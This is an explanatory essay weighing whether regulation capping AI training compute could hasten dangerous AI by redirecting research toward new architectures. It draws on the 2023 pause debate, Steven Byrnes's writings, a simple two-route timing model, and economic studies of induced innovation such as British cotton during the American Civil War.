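# Could regulation that slows AI scaling speed up dangerous AI by redirecting research toward new architectures?

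## The claim, and what a reader needs to know to judge it

Over the past decade, developers have made artificial intelligence more capable largely by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power (compute). Some people who fear the results want governments to limit the compute used to train the largest models. The redirection argument against such limits is that researchers barred from building bigger models would look for better algorithms instead, and might reach a dangerous kind of AI sooner, or with less warning, than they would have without the limits.

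Opponents of AI regulation use this argument, and so do some people who think AI could end in catastrophe. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher in the second group, doubts that language models will ever transform the world. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he guessed that interventions against scaling would speed up algorithmic progress.

A limit on scaling might well speed up the search for better algorithms and still delay dangerous AI, if the faster search did not make up for the lost compute. Evidence that researchers would change what they work on is therefore not enough to show that a limit would backfire.

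### Compute and algorithms

The usual measure of training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer carries out during training, written FLOP. For a standard language model a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text comes out at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Laboratories also spend compute on experiments, in which researchers try out ideas, usually on smaller models, and on running finished models for customers. A rule about the size of the final training run does not touch either of these.

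Algorithmic progress means better methods, which give the same capability from less compute or more capability from the same compute. *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* (johnswentworth, 2023) describes a test that a group at OpenAI ran in 2020. They took image-recognition models that had been the best available at various times since 2012 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The compute needed fell roughly 44-fold over about seven years, halving about every fifteen months. The test covered only one task and a fixed, old target, so this rate can't be assumed to hold for language models.

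Gains from more compute and better methods roughly multiply. A developer with ten times the compute and methods three times as efficient can match what the old methods would achieve with thirty times the compute. A cap on training compute limits compute but still lets methods improve. If methods for language models improved as fast as they did in the AlexNet test, then after seven years a training run at the cap would match a run 44 times larger that used the methods available when the cap began.

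That erosion would happen even if no researcher changed what they worked on, and it is a problem for anyone who wants a cap to last. Redirection is a separate effect. It would require the cap to make algorithms improve faster than they otherwise would have.

The multiplication is only a first approximation, because some methods help more at large scale than at small scale, and a new method may do things the old one could not do with any amount of compute.

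### Architectures and new paradigms

A model's architecture is the design of how its parts process information and pass it on. The dominant architecture is the transformer, introduced in 2017. It passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from each position in the text with information from earlier positions, and another operation then transforms the result at each position separately. The recurrent networks that came earlier read one token at a time and kept a running summary. Each step depended on the result of the one before, so developers could not spread their training over many chips nearly as well as they can with transformers.

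Most architectural work today produces more efficient versions of the same kind of model. A "mixture of experts" model, for example, saves compute by using only a fraction of its parameters for each token. It still learns mainly from predicting text and still improves with scale, and evaluators can test it for dangerous abilities in much the same way as before.

A new paradigm would differ in kind. Byrnes has in mind systems that are closer to the human brain and rely far more on learning from trial and reward than language models do. The boundary is not sharp, because developers now give language models a good deal of training by trial and reward on top of text prediction, and it is debatable whether that already makes them a new paradigm.

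The two outcomes carry different risks. If a cap leads researchers to a more efficient transformer, they recover some of the progress that scaling would have given them, with a kind of system that people already know how to examine. The worry about "less warning" is mostly that a new paradigm could bring abilities that nobody was testing for, at a level of compute that no regulator was watching.

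*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, claims that leading laboratories will not risk new paradigms while scaling language models still produces results, but that if scaling ever stopped working, they would spend a few months trying out proposals they already have. On that view, a legal limit on scaling might have some of the same effect as a technical one. But the post also predicts that scaling would then resume where it left off, which a legal cap would prevent.

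### How policy can slow scaling

A government that wants to slow scaling can cap the amount of compute used to train any single model. Laboratories would keep their chips and could use them for hundreds of small runs instead of one enormous one, so researchers may end up with more compute for experiments than they had before. Of all the policies here, this one fits the redirection argument best. How easy the cap is to enforce depends heavily on its level. *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, points out that it is much easier to monitor every run above 10²⁶ FLOP than every run above 10²⁰.

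A government can also limit hardware, by restricting how many advanced chips a company may hold or how many data centres it may build. This leaves less compute for everything, including experiments. Researchers may want to turn to algorithms just as much as they would under a cap on training runs, but they would have less compute for testing their ideas.

Export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to particular countries. They work like a hardware limit in those countries, while scaling continues elsewhere. Participants in the 2023 debate about a pause (described below) saw export bans chiefly as a way to enforce an agreement against governments that didn't join it. In *Pause For Thought*, a review of that debate on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expected such bans to slow China "a little", until its own chips were good enough.

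Many rules that mention training compute don't limit it. They set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. If the duty is to notify a regulator or publish a safety plan, a developer who complies may still train a model ten times larger, which a cap at the same threshold would prohibit. The redirection argument therefore applies only weakly to reporting thresholds, because they take away nothing that researchers would need to replace. At most, a developer might shrink a training run to stay just under the threshold, which makes sense only if the duties are more burdensome than the lost performance. The argument applies more strongly if regulators can refuse permission to train above the threshold, since a licence that nobody can get has the same effect as a cap.

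### The 2023 debate over a pause

Much of the current argument comes from disputes over *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale technological risks. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute later counted 31,810 signatures.

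The signatories wanted research to continue but to be "refocused" on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy, among other things. So they expected a limit on scaling to move effort elsewhere, and they hoped it would go into safety. People who make the redirection argument share that expectation, but they guess that the effort would go into new architectures that could bring dangerous AI sooner.

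Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered that most researchers agreed the total computation in a training run was a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. That was probably true of the models of the day. But the proxy gets worse as methods improve, and it would get worse fastest if regulation redirected research toward new architectures.

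That September Ben West, of the Center for Effective Altruism, organised a written debate on whether to push for a pause. In his announcement, *Debate series*, he noted that the March letter seemed unlikely to succeed but had drawn a lot of attention to the strategy of slowing AI. Nearly all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause could work and whether it would help.

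Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against a pause in an essay that the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* dates to 16 September. Alexander reproduced her list of ten effects she thought a pause would have, and only one comes near the redirection argument. She expected legal laboratories to exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model, for instance with models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently, and she thought this would distort research "in hard-to-predict ways". Her example comes from within the existing paradigm, and she did not say in that passage that the distortion would bring dangerous AI sooner.

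Alexander published his own post in October, and he leaned the other way on the central point. He wrote that a pause might slow algorithmic progress "very slightly", because researchers would have fewer big models on which to test new algorithms. This is weak evidence, since he offered no measurement and made the remark in passing while explaining a different objection. But it does show that an informed observer could expect the same policy to slow algorithmic progress a little.

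He took the erosion of limits more seriously. He imagined a government that let only heavily regulated companies own a computer bigger than a laptop. Because training methods get more efficient every year and laptops get faster, people could eventually, perhaps decades from now, train a leading model on a laptop. He also tried a forecasting tool that put the arrival of the "singularity" (runaway progress driven by AI) at 2040. With the most drastic limits on compute he could enter, the latest date it gave was 2070. That is a long delay, though the estimate depends on what the tool's makers assumed about algorithms.

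### Hardware overhang and relocation

Critics of compute limits often raise the redirection argument alongside two other objections, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

A hardware overhang builds up when chips accumulate or improve during a pause, so that developers can make a sudden jump once it ends. Suppose a cap limits the largest training run to 10²⁶ FLOP for two years, when developers would otherwise have quadrupled its compute each year. When the cap ends, they could in principle immediately train a model with sixteen times the compute. Alexander explained that such a jump is concerning because, unlike gradual progress, it doesn't let people find and fix faults in relatively simple systems.

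AI Impacts set out two conditions for such a jump. First, the limit must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it. Second, developers must be able to catch up to where they would have been without the limit. Full catch-up is doubtful because developers learn from each training run. A laboratory would do better at a run of 10²⁸ FLOP if it had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. A government that raised its limit step by step would avoid most of the jump.

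Redirection, if it happens at all, happens while the limit is in force, so a government that kept its cap forever would avoid the overhang but could still face redirection. In the same AI Impacts analysis, the writer treats a shift of effort from compute to algorithms as a separate idea and briefly dismisses it ("Sounds very false"). The reasons given are that a laboratory's staff probably cannot switch easily from building bigger runs to inventing better methods, and that if the laboratory could have made faster algorithmic progress, it is hard to see why it had not already done so. The writer called part of this a "vague sense", which seems fair. The two effects could also compound, because better algorithms found during a pause would multiply whatever developers later gained from the stored-up hardware.

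The other related effect is relocation. If some countries limit scaling and others do not, companies and researchers may move, or laboratories abroad may catch up. Belrose's list includes several examples, such as the least cautious researchers leaving for other countries and governments outside the pause stepping up their own AI programmes. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, which may be true but does not apply to a longer pause. In all these cases the work stays much the same but happens elsewhere. A worldwide agreement to limit scaling would prevent relocation if governments could enforce it. But it would not reduce redirection and might increase it, because nobody could scale and better algorithms would be the only way to get ahead.

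### Why the question matters in late 2026

All this was hypothetical in 2023, but in 2026 leading laboratories have paused some of their training, and their leaders have called for a slower pace. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from September 2025, goes further. It has 134,015 signatures and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

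At least on paper, a prohibition worded that way covers every route to superintelligence, including new algorithms, whereas a pause on large training runs or a legal compute limit set in FLOP covers only scaling. Researchers whose large run is paused are still employed and, unless the limit also applies to hardware, still have their chips.

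## What would have to be true for the argument to hold

Byrnes published *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* in April 2023, five weeks after the open letter. He asked what follows if large language models never become "transformative AI", meaning AI that radically changes the world. His view of a pause on record-sized training runs depended on what kind of system transformative AI will be. He thought the pause was probably good if it will be a language model, and maybe good if it will belong to a somewhat broader class of systems. If it will fall outside that class, as he thought most likely, he considered the pause "probably counterproductive".

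His reason was that in the last case, what is missing is ideas. He thought someone with the right algorithm could manage with the compute used for GPT-4, and perhaps with far less. A limit on larger runs would therefore restrict compute that nobody needs yet.

That alone would make the limit useless but harmless. Byrnes's conclusion that it would do harm also depends on his guess that limits on scaling speed up algorithmic progress. He thought scaling and algorithmic progress currently trade off against each other, but in the post he wrote only that this happens "for various reasons". He gave some of them in the comments after a reader challenged him.

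### Byrnes's reasons and the replies

The reader objected that language models help people write code and do research faster, whether or not they are themselves the dangerous kind of AI, so pausing them should also slow the search for new algorithms.

Byrnes agreed that this was one consideration and added two more on the same side. Researchers may need to experiment with many runs of GPT-4's size or larger to make algorithmic progress. A pause might also cut the profits that companies would otherwise reinvest in research.

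On the other hand, he thought enormous training runs might distract from algorithmic work. A pause would also make it cheaper to reach the cutting edge, so a wider range of researchers and companies would get there and compete more narrowly on algorithms, because nobody could win by building a bigger model.

He judged that a pause would probably lead to more algorithmic progress on balance, but he didn't have "great confidence" in this. He reached that view partly because he gave little weight to AI research assistants, which he put in the same category as programming libraries and question-and-answer websites for coders. The reader leaned the other way, though neither of them had any measurements. He doubted that a pause would add much to the effort already going into algorithms, though he was "pretty uncertain", and he was wary of letting AI tools speed up the research that produces better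 AI.

Another commenter pointed out that a huge number of researchers already work on algorithms, and many of them have long opposed scaling. Byrnes replied that insights do not appear as soon as people look for them. Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for reasoning with probabilities, in 1982, and Byrnes could see no good reason why nobody had done so in 1962. People have also known for decades that flexible planning at several levels of detail matters in human thought, but nobody has got it to work well in AI. This is a fair defence of his claim that big ideas remain undiscovered, but it weakens the redirection argument. If decades of looking have not produced an idea, extra researchers may not find it much sooner.

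Byrnes has since given another reason for his doubts about efforts to delay AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, he complained that public campaigns against advanced AI focus on language models. Researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can then present themselves as the campaigners' allies. He wrote that almost everyone he could think of doing this work already described it in terms that suggest safety, such as "robustness" and "interpretability". Campaigns could therefore speed up a new paradigm by making it respectable, even if nobody left a scaling team to work on it.

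### A test with two routes

Suppose that without any new rule, scaling would produce dangerous AI in S years and some other route would produce it in A years. Danger arrives by whichever route is faster, after min(S, A) years. Now suppose a rule stops scaling for good and multiplies the speed of progress on the other route by k. This k is a net figure. It includes the researchers who switch to the other route, but also the worse tools and the lost profits, so it can be below 1. The other route now takes A/k years, and the rule hastens danger only if

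A/k < min(S, A)

This means that k must be greater than 1 and also greater than A/S.

Suppose A is 20 years and S is 8, which are illustrations and not estimates. Then k must exceed 20/8, or 2.5, for the argument to hold. If the rule made work on the other route go 50% faster, which would be a large effect, dangerous AI would arrive after about 13 years, still about five years later than through scaling.

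If scaling would never have produced dangerous AI, the only date that matters is A, and any k above 1 brings it closer.

| k | Danger arrives under the rule after | Change if scaling would have taken 8 years | Change if scaling would never have got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 years | 17 years later | 5 years later |
| 1.5 | 13.3 years | 5.3 years later | 6.7 years sooner |
| 2.5 | 8 years | none | 12 years sooner |
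| 4 | 5 years | 3 years sooner | 15 years sooner |

In a footnote to the 2023 post, Byrnes said it would be enough for language models to improve so slowly that another route got there first, even if scaling did not fail completely. In the terms of the test, he assumed that A is smaller than S, which would make any k above 1 harmful.

People who are unsure about scaling have to weigh the last two columns against each other. On these numbers, someone who cares only about the expected date and thinks k would be 1.5 should favour the rule if they put the chance that scaling never produces dangerous AI below about 44 percent, and oppose it otherwise. If k is only 1.1, the break-even point rises to about 85 percent.

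How long the rule lasts also matters, because the test assumes the rule stays in force until danger arrives. Suppose a pause lasts six months, k is 2 during the pause, and researchers then return to their earlier work. The other route would lead to dangerous AI in 19.5 years instead of 20. Even if scaling is a dead end, a short pause can't do much harm through redirection unless k is very large or the change in research habits outlasts the pause.

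The weakest part of this model is the assumption that the two routes are separate. A dangerous system might need a new idea and then a very large training run. Byrnes himself granted that some scaling would eventually be needed, though perhaps not much. If the run is larger than the rule allows, finding the idea early does not make the dangerous system arrive sooner while the rule holds. Progress on one route may also help the other, since language models improved by scaling might help researchers find the new idea.

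Better algorithms can also make language models dangerous without any increase in compute. Suppose that would take 10,000 times today's effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and reaches that level in 3.7 years. With compute frozen, better methods alone would take 8.4 years. To get there in under 3.7 years, efficiency would have to grow more than twelvefold a year, which means doubling at least 2.3 times or so as often as before. So a rule that freezes compute could greatly speed up algorithmic progress and still delay dangerous language models.

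### The conditions

For the redirection argument to hold, the following would need to be true, or close to it:

- Scaling would not reach dangerous AI first. (If it would, the argument needs a large k, as in the first example.)
- Researchers and money can move from scaling to new approaches.
- Inventing a new approach takes little compute.
- Small experiments stay legal.
- Scaling currently crowds out work on new approaches.

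The legal condition is the easiest to meet, because a cap on large training runs does not by itself restrict small ones. A government could also ban research into better algorithms, but Byrnes thought that regulating researchers who play with toy models and publish the results online was too unlikely to be worth discussing.

Moving people is harder, since a laboratory's staff may not be able to switch easily, as AI Impacts argues. Investors who funded large training runs for the expected revenue may prefer to take their money elsewhere. Extra researchers also tend to duplicate each other's work. If progress rises with the square root of effort, which is only an assumption, a k of 2.5 would require more than six times the effort the other route gets today.

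The evidence seems most mixed on the condition that invention needs little compute. Byrnes argued from the human brain, estimating that a single good graphics chip can perform more operations per second than the brain's calculations require. By 2025 he was guessing that one consumer gaming chip would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. But that guess is about training a system once somebody knows how. Finding out how could take thousands of failed experiments, and researchers may need large experiments to see that some ideas work.

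A researcher limited to small training runs might test an idea that would work well at scale and see nothing remarkable. The history of language models gives some reason to worry about this. An earlier study estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested key innovations from those years in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also observes that many past improvements in language-model training helped more at larger amounts of compute.

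In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Byrnes himself drew on work by Gundlach and his co-authors to guess how much the core learning algorithm had improved. Apart from the transformer itself, he guessed, changes to it had made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. At that rate, seven years of better core algorithms would multiply a capped training run about sixfold, compared with 44-fold at the rate of the AlexNet test. Better data and several other kinds of improvement would add to that. Byrnes stressed that he was no expert on training language models and had written the post quickly. If he is right, though, a cap on language models would lose its effect more slowly than many people assume.

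He did not think this carries over to a new paradigm. He expects one that would not depend on large bodies of training data and would need very little compute, so researchers could try ideas much faster than they can with language models. Whether the compute condition holds therefore depends partly on what sort of AI the redirected researchers would be looking for. The history above suggests that a cap would slow the search for a better transformer, but it may not be much of a guide if they are looking for something like the brain's learning algorithm.

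The argument requires that scaling leaves work on new ideas short of people, chips, money or attention. If laboratories already fund every promising new idea alongside their large training runs, banning those runs would not free any resource that this work lacks.

### Would a rule improve on what laboratories choose?

AI Impacts asked why a laboratory that could make faster algorithmic progress had not already done so. Leading laboratories want more capable AI and know their own research options far better than any official does. They could move staff from scaling to algorithms whenever they thought it would get them there sooner. For the argument to hold, a rule meant to slow them down would have to push them onto a faster route to capable AI than the one they had chosen, which would be surprising.

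A laboratory could be right to choose scaling even if long shots are the quickest way to a new paradigm. It has investors and customers to satisfy, and a larger version of a product that already works is a safer bet than an idea that may take ten years or fail. Any company that stops scaling on its own will also have a weaker product than its rivals for as long as the new idea takes, but a rule that binds all of them removes that penalty. And the newcomers Byrnes had in mind, who could reach the cutting edge more cheaply during a pause, would make their own choices about what to research.

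These answers make it believable that k could be somewhat above 1, but not that it could be 2.5, which would require laboratories and everyone who funds research to be neglecting new approaches on a huge scale. The objection therefore seriously weakens the argument if scaling is on course to produce dangerous AI soon. If scaling is a dead end, the objection matters much less, because a small acceleration is then enough for the argument to hold.

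### Less warning instead of less time

People sometimes make the separate claim that limits on scaling would lead to a more dangerous kind of AI, whether or not it came sooner. The two-route test can't settle this because it measures only when dangerous AI arrives. In the first example, a rule that bans scaling and has no effect on the other route (k = 1) delays dangerous AI by twelve years. But the first dangerous system would then need no giant data centre, so people may have less warning of it.

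*Foom & Doom 1* contains Byrnes's fullest account of why such a system would be worse. He expects that once a new paradigm does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work. He guesses that this will take at most two years of calendar time, and he does not rule out that it could happen within a single training run. He also expects that developers will not release early versions, because their costs would be so low that they wouldn't need revenue, and an engineer's time would be better spent making the system smarter than preparing a product.

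A regulator in that world would have little information to act on. Large data centres are visible, and only a few companies can afford them. But Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train the new kind of system once its method was known, so knowing where every giant data centre is would help only slightly. Tests would also be less reliable. He expects the system to keep learning while it is in use, so it might fail a test for a dangerous ability and then learn that ability a week later. He also thinks systems that rely mainly on trial and reward are harder to make safe than language models, whose abilities come mostly from imitating people.

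Nearly all of the argument depends on two guesses, that the new paradigm will need little compute and that it will need little further work after its first successes. The brain shows that a general learner can run on modest hardware, but it is weaker evidence that the first version people build will do so. Byrnes wrote in 2026 that a sufficiently slapdash early implementation might leave room for a 20-fold improvement in efficiency. Even a system that needed 20 times the compute he expects would be tiny by today's standards, so that gap hardly matters to his argument. If he is wrong by a factor of a million, the system would need a data centre, and governments could watch it much as they watch language models. He also concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare among technologies with very large profits at stake.

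Lifting the rule also wouldn't prevent the compute-light system. In the example, it would still arrive within 20 years, and by then dangerous language models would have existed for twelve years. Someone who fears the new paradigm most might still want scaling to continue if they think experience with language models would help people cope with it. They might also worry that a government with a compute cap would feel protected and stop looking for dangers the cap doesn't cover. But a delay gives researchers time to prepare. Byrnes argues that they can start now by studying how the brain works, and that they need to do this before the new paradigm looks important to anyone else.

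### Language models since 2023

The likelihood that scaling would reach dangerous AI first depends on how one interprets the last three years. In 2023 Byrnes distinguished two groups of people who expected language models to plateau. Some were unimpressed by existing models or thought that data and compute would run out. Others, including Byrnes, had theoretical reasons for thinking that language models lack something essential. Progress since then has weakened the first group's case by overcoming many of the limits they pointed to.

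The theoretical view is harder to test. In early 2026 Liron, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, told Byrnes that AI agents could now handle programming tasks that take people many hours, perhaps as many as fourteen by one measure. Byrnes replied that he had never had a strong view on how far language models would get, but he supposed that if he had been forced to guess, the result would have surprised him. That June he added a note to his 2023 post saying that he basically stood by it but regretted the word "plateau", since chess engines improve every year and are not going to take over the world. He wrote that he should have said language models may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others that matter.

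Byrnes told Liron that he thinks language models will always be bad at endlessly building new knowledge on top of other new knowledge. Most of a language model's knowledge is stored in its parameters during training, and anything it discovers later has to fit into the limited text it can process at one time. He doubts that millions of language models, sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new training data, would invent science and technology as humans did without outside help. He also warned against generalising from programming, because AI companies have spent heavily on specialised training data for it.

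This may be right, but language models could make almost any amount of progress on other things without disproving a claim about what they will never do. Byrnes has also withheld some of his reasons because he fears they could help people build dangerous AI, so outsiders can't check them.

The two-route test depends less on whether language models will ever match people at everything than on whether they could become dangerous without doing so. When Liron pressed him on this, Byrnes leaned towards thinking that the missing ability is needed to take over the world, and a little later said "Maybe I should just say I don't know." If language models can be dangerous without that ability, S could be short even if Byrnes is right that they will never have it.

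Better language models also change k, because the more they help with research, the more a pause would slow the search for new algorithms. In 2025, Byrnes still expected them to remain ordinary productivity tools in that search, which is a much bolder position than it was in 2023.

But the progress has also come from new methods. Developers taught models to reason at length before answering and used reinforcement learning to train them on problems with checkable answers. Byrnes counts both among the important algorithmic changes that efficiency figures don't capture. The last three years are therefore better evidence for a route that combines scale with new methods than for scaling alone.

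All this makes it less likely that language models are a dead end, though nobody has shown that they aren't. That can be enough to change someone's view of a cap. With the illustrative dates above and k at 1.5, a person whose confidence in a dead end has fallen from 80 percent to 40 percent should switch from opposing the cap to narrowly supporting it.

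## What happened in other industries when a key input became scarce or limited

Nobody has measured how much a limit on scaling would speed up work on other routes to advanced AI (k in the two-route test). But other industries have lost much of an important input because of war, price rises or treaties, and economists have studied how inventors responded.

A shortage can change what inventors work on, which is enough to raise k above 1. It might also speed up an industry's overall progress. If scaling would reach dangerous AI first, only an overall speed-up would make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

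### Why a shortage might redirect invention

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", meaning invention that saves on whatever has become expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, pointed out that it isn't clear whether Hicks meant the direction of invention, its overall rate, or both. An effect on direction is easy to explain, since a firm will spend its research budget where the savings are largest. An effect on the overall rate needs a further explanation, perhaps that firms settle for "good enough" until a shock makes them try harder. That does not sound much like the leading AI laboratories, which already compete intensely.

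Daron Acemoglu later showed that inventors may turn toward the plentiful input instead of trying to save the scarce one. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, sets out the theory for an industry with two inputs, each of which needs its own machines. Scarcity raises the price of goods made from an input, which makes inventing machines for that input more profitable. But it also means less of the input passes through machines, so inventors have a smaller market.

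The winner depends on how easily buyers can swap one input for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, a 1 percent rise in an input's relative price leads buyers to cut its relative use by about 2 percent. In the simplest version of the theory, the long-run result is

N₁/N₂ ∝ (Z₁/Z₂)^(σ − 1)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of machine designs for each input and Z₁ and Z₂ are the quantities of the inputs. Suppose input 1 becomes twice as plentiful relative to input 2. If σ is 3, the relative number of designs for input 1 quadruples. If σ is 0.5, it falls by about 30 percent, because inventors concentrate on the scarce input. When σ is above 2, new machines raise demand for the plentiful input so much that its relative price ends up higher than before.

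The theory suggests that if nothing else can easily replace compute, a cap on training compute would lead researchers to get more out of each permitted operation, mostly by building more efficient versions of existing models. They would turn to approaches that need little compute only if those approaches were a good substitute for large models. Anyone who fears that a cap would produce a new paradigm is therefore assuming that substitution is fairly easy. Economists have not settled how easily even researchers' time can replace compute in AI.

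The theory also concerns the relative amounts of invention for different inputs, so it gives no reason to expect more invention in total. Reducing one input without increasing another shrinks the overall market for new machines.

### British cotton in the American Civil War

In 1860 British mills got 77 percent of their raw cotton from the United States and 17 percent from India. After the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded Southern ports. Output in the British industry fell by as much as half, and India's share of cotton imports reached 74 percent in 1862. Indian cotton was dirtier and had shorter fibres than American cotton, and its small seeds were hard to remove with existing machines.

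Hanlon collected British patent records for 1855 to 1876. He picked out three kinds of machine that dealt with these faults: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibres; and carding machines designed to remove dirt. He compared them with 19 other technologies for preparing and spinning fibre. Before the war the three kinds made up 4 to 6 percent of these patents. Their share rose above 15 percent during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6 percent by 1867. Hanlon's estimates, which allow for changes in the other technologies, imply that patenting of the three kinds roughly tripled. The increase was statistically significant even under a very conservative test designed for small numbers of groups. It was about as large for patents whose owners thought them worth a renewal fee after three years, but that result was not significant under the same test.

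This is an unusually clear case of redirection, but the technology improved less than the tripling of patents might suggest. Hanlon estimated that in 1862 spinners lost 22 percent of the weight of Indian cotton as waste, compared with 9.6 percent for other cotton. By 1866 to 1868, the figure for Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5 and 17.9 percent. After several years of intense invention, spinners had closed between a third and just over half of the gap.

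The evidence on whether the shortage sped up invention overall is mixed. Patents for preparation and spinning combined rose during the war, so inventors were not just moving between machines within that category. But patents for weaving and finishing cloth did not rise, and neither did patents across all other industries. The extra effort may have come from people who would otherwise have invented something else. The blockade did not give Britain more cotton cloth sooner, and raw cotton prices stayed high until after the war.

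Patents for carding machines rose before patents for gins, because many of them covered modifications to machines that mills already owned. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, took orders during the war to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. Gin patents did not peak until 1863 or 1864, since they often involved entirely new machines and British firms had little experience making gins. Dobson & Barlow had made none just before the war and then went through four designs in about four years. If AI researchers responded in the same way, they would adapt transformers first and take longer to develop unfamiliar architectures.

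Inventors also had reason to expect the shortage to last. By 1862 some people thought the South would never regain its old output, partly because they expected slavery to end. That made new machines for Indian cotton a better investment than a shortage of a few months would have. A pause in AI scaling that everyone expects to end after six months would give researchers much less reason to pursue new architectures.

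Prices fit Acemoglu's theory too. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton fell at first, but began to recover in October 1862 and returned to its pre-war level, even though Indian cotton was now far more plentiful relative to American. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their markets were too small to attract much invention, and their relative prices mostly stayed low. Hanlon acknowledged that machine makers learning as they made more equipment suited to Indian cotton could also explain the pattern.

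### Fuel prices and the difference between direction and speed

Economists have a much longer record of how inventors responded to the sharp rise in energy prices in the 1970s. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher prices led to more energy-saving inventions. The quality of existing knowledge, which he measured using patent citations, also had a strong effect, so inventors needed useful work to build on as well as an incentive. This supports Byrnes's point that important ideas can stay undiscovered for decades, and makes a quick response to a cap less likely if the missing ideas are deep ones.

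Car makers redirected their research as well. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied patents from 80 countries and found that firms facing higher fuel prices, including taxes, tended to patent more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less internal combustion technology. The fall in engine patents suggests that firms shifted at least some of their effort from engines to the alternatives. Aghion and colleagues also found that firms' past inventions influenced what they developed next. A laboratory with years of experience in scaling transformers might likewise prefer making them more efficient to developing a new architecture.

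Neither result shows whether the industry's overall progress sped up. Research on other crises has the same problem. *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Clancy's review of such research, describes how the share of American patent applications related to remote work jumped during the covid-19 pandemic, but that share could rise even if the total number of applications stayed flat or fell.

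Newell and his co-authors separated the direction of innovation from its speed. They collected the prices and features of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters from Sears catalogues and other public sources, covering parts of the period from 1958 to 1993. They counted it as overall progress when manufacturers could make a machine with the same features at lower cost, and as a change of direction when energy efficiency became cheaper to add relative to the rest of the machine.

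Higher energy prices changed the direction of progress for both kinds of air conditioner. In 1975 a room air conditioner that used 10 percent less energy cost about 4 percent more to make. The estimates imply that a 10 percent rise in electricity prices reduced this extra cost by roughly a tenth. Newell and colleagues found no significant effect on the direction of progress for gas water heaters, even though gas prices had risen more steeply than electricity prices. They also found no significant effect of energy prices on the overall rate of progress for any of the three products.

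The three economists also looked at regulation. In the few years after Congress passed minimum efficiency standards for appliances in 1987, progress in room air conditioners shifted toward energy efficiency, but again its overall rate didn't clearly change. The economists acknowledged that other events in those years might explain the shift. Even so, this is the most direct evidence here on whether a rule that changes what inventors work on also makes them faster, and it suggests that such a rule doesn't.

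Redirection can have large effects even if overall speed doesn't change. In an earlier version of the paper, Newell and colleagues estimated that rising energy prices since 1973 accounted for a quarter to a half of the efficiency improvement in the models on sale over two decades. That share includes gains from manufacturers choosing to sell more efficient models they already knew how to make. A good part of the remaining improvement seems to have been independent of both prices and rules.

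### Technologies that stopped and started again

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which a technology had stopped improving while its most important input kept getting better. He reasoned that if pausing AI would create a hardware overhang, some other technology should have paused for an outside reason and then quickly returned to its old trend once it could use the better input.

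The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and there was little further progress until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the Second World War, and in 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time. Two years of very rapid progress followed, then progress stalled again with the record not quite back to its pre-war trend. Heninger noted that few people put much money into record-breaking cars. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

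Some other graphs also show slow progress followed by fast progress. Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up because the next generation needed three technical changes at once. Particle accelerators improved slowly as each design reached its limits, then quickly when physicists introduced a new one. In both cases, a new design took over after an old approach stopped working, which is close to what Byrnes expects in AI. But because technical difficulty caused the slow periods, these cases don't show that a legal limit would make the next design arrive earlier.

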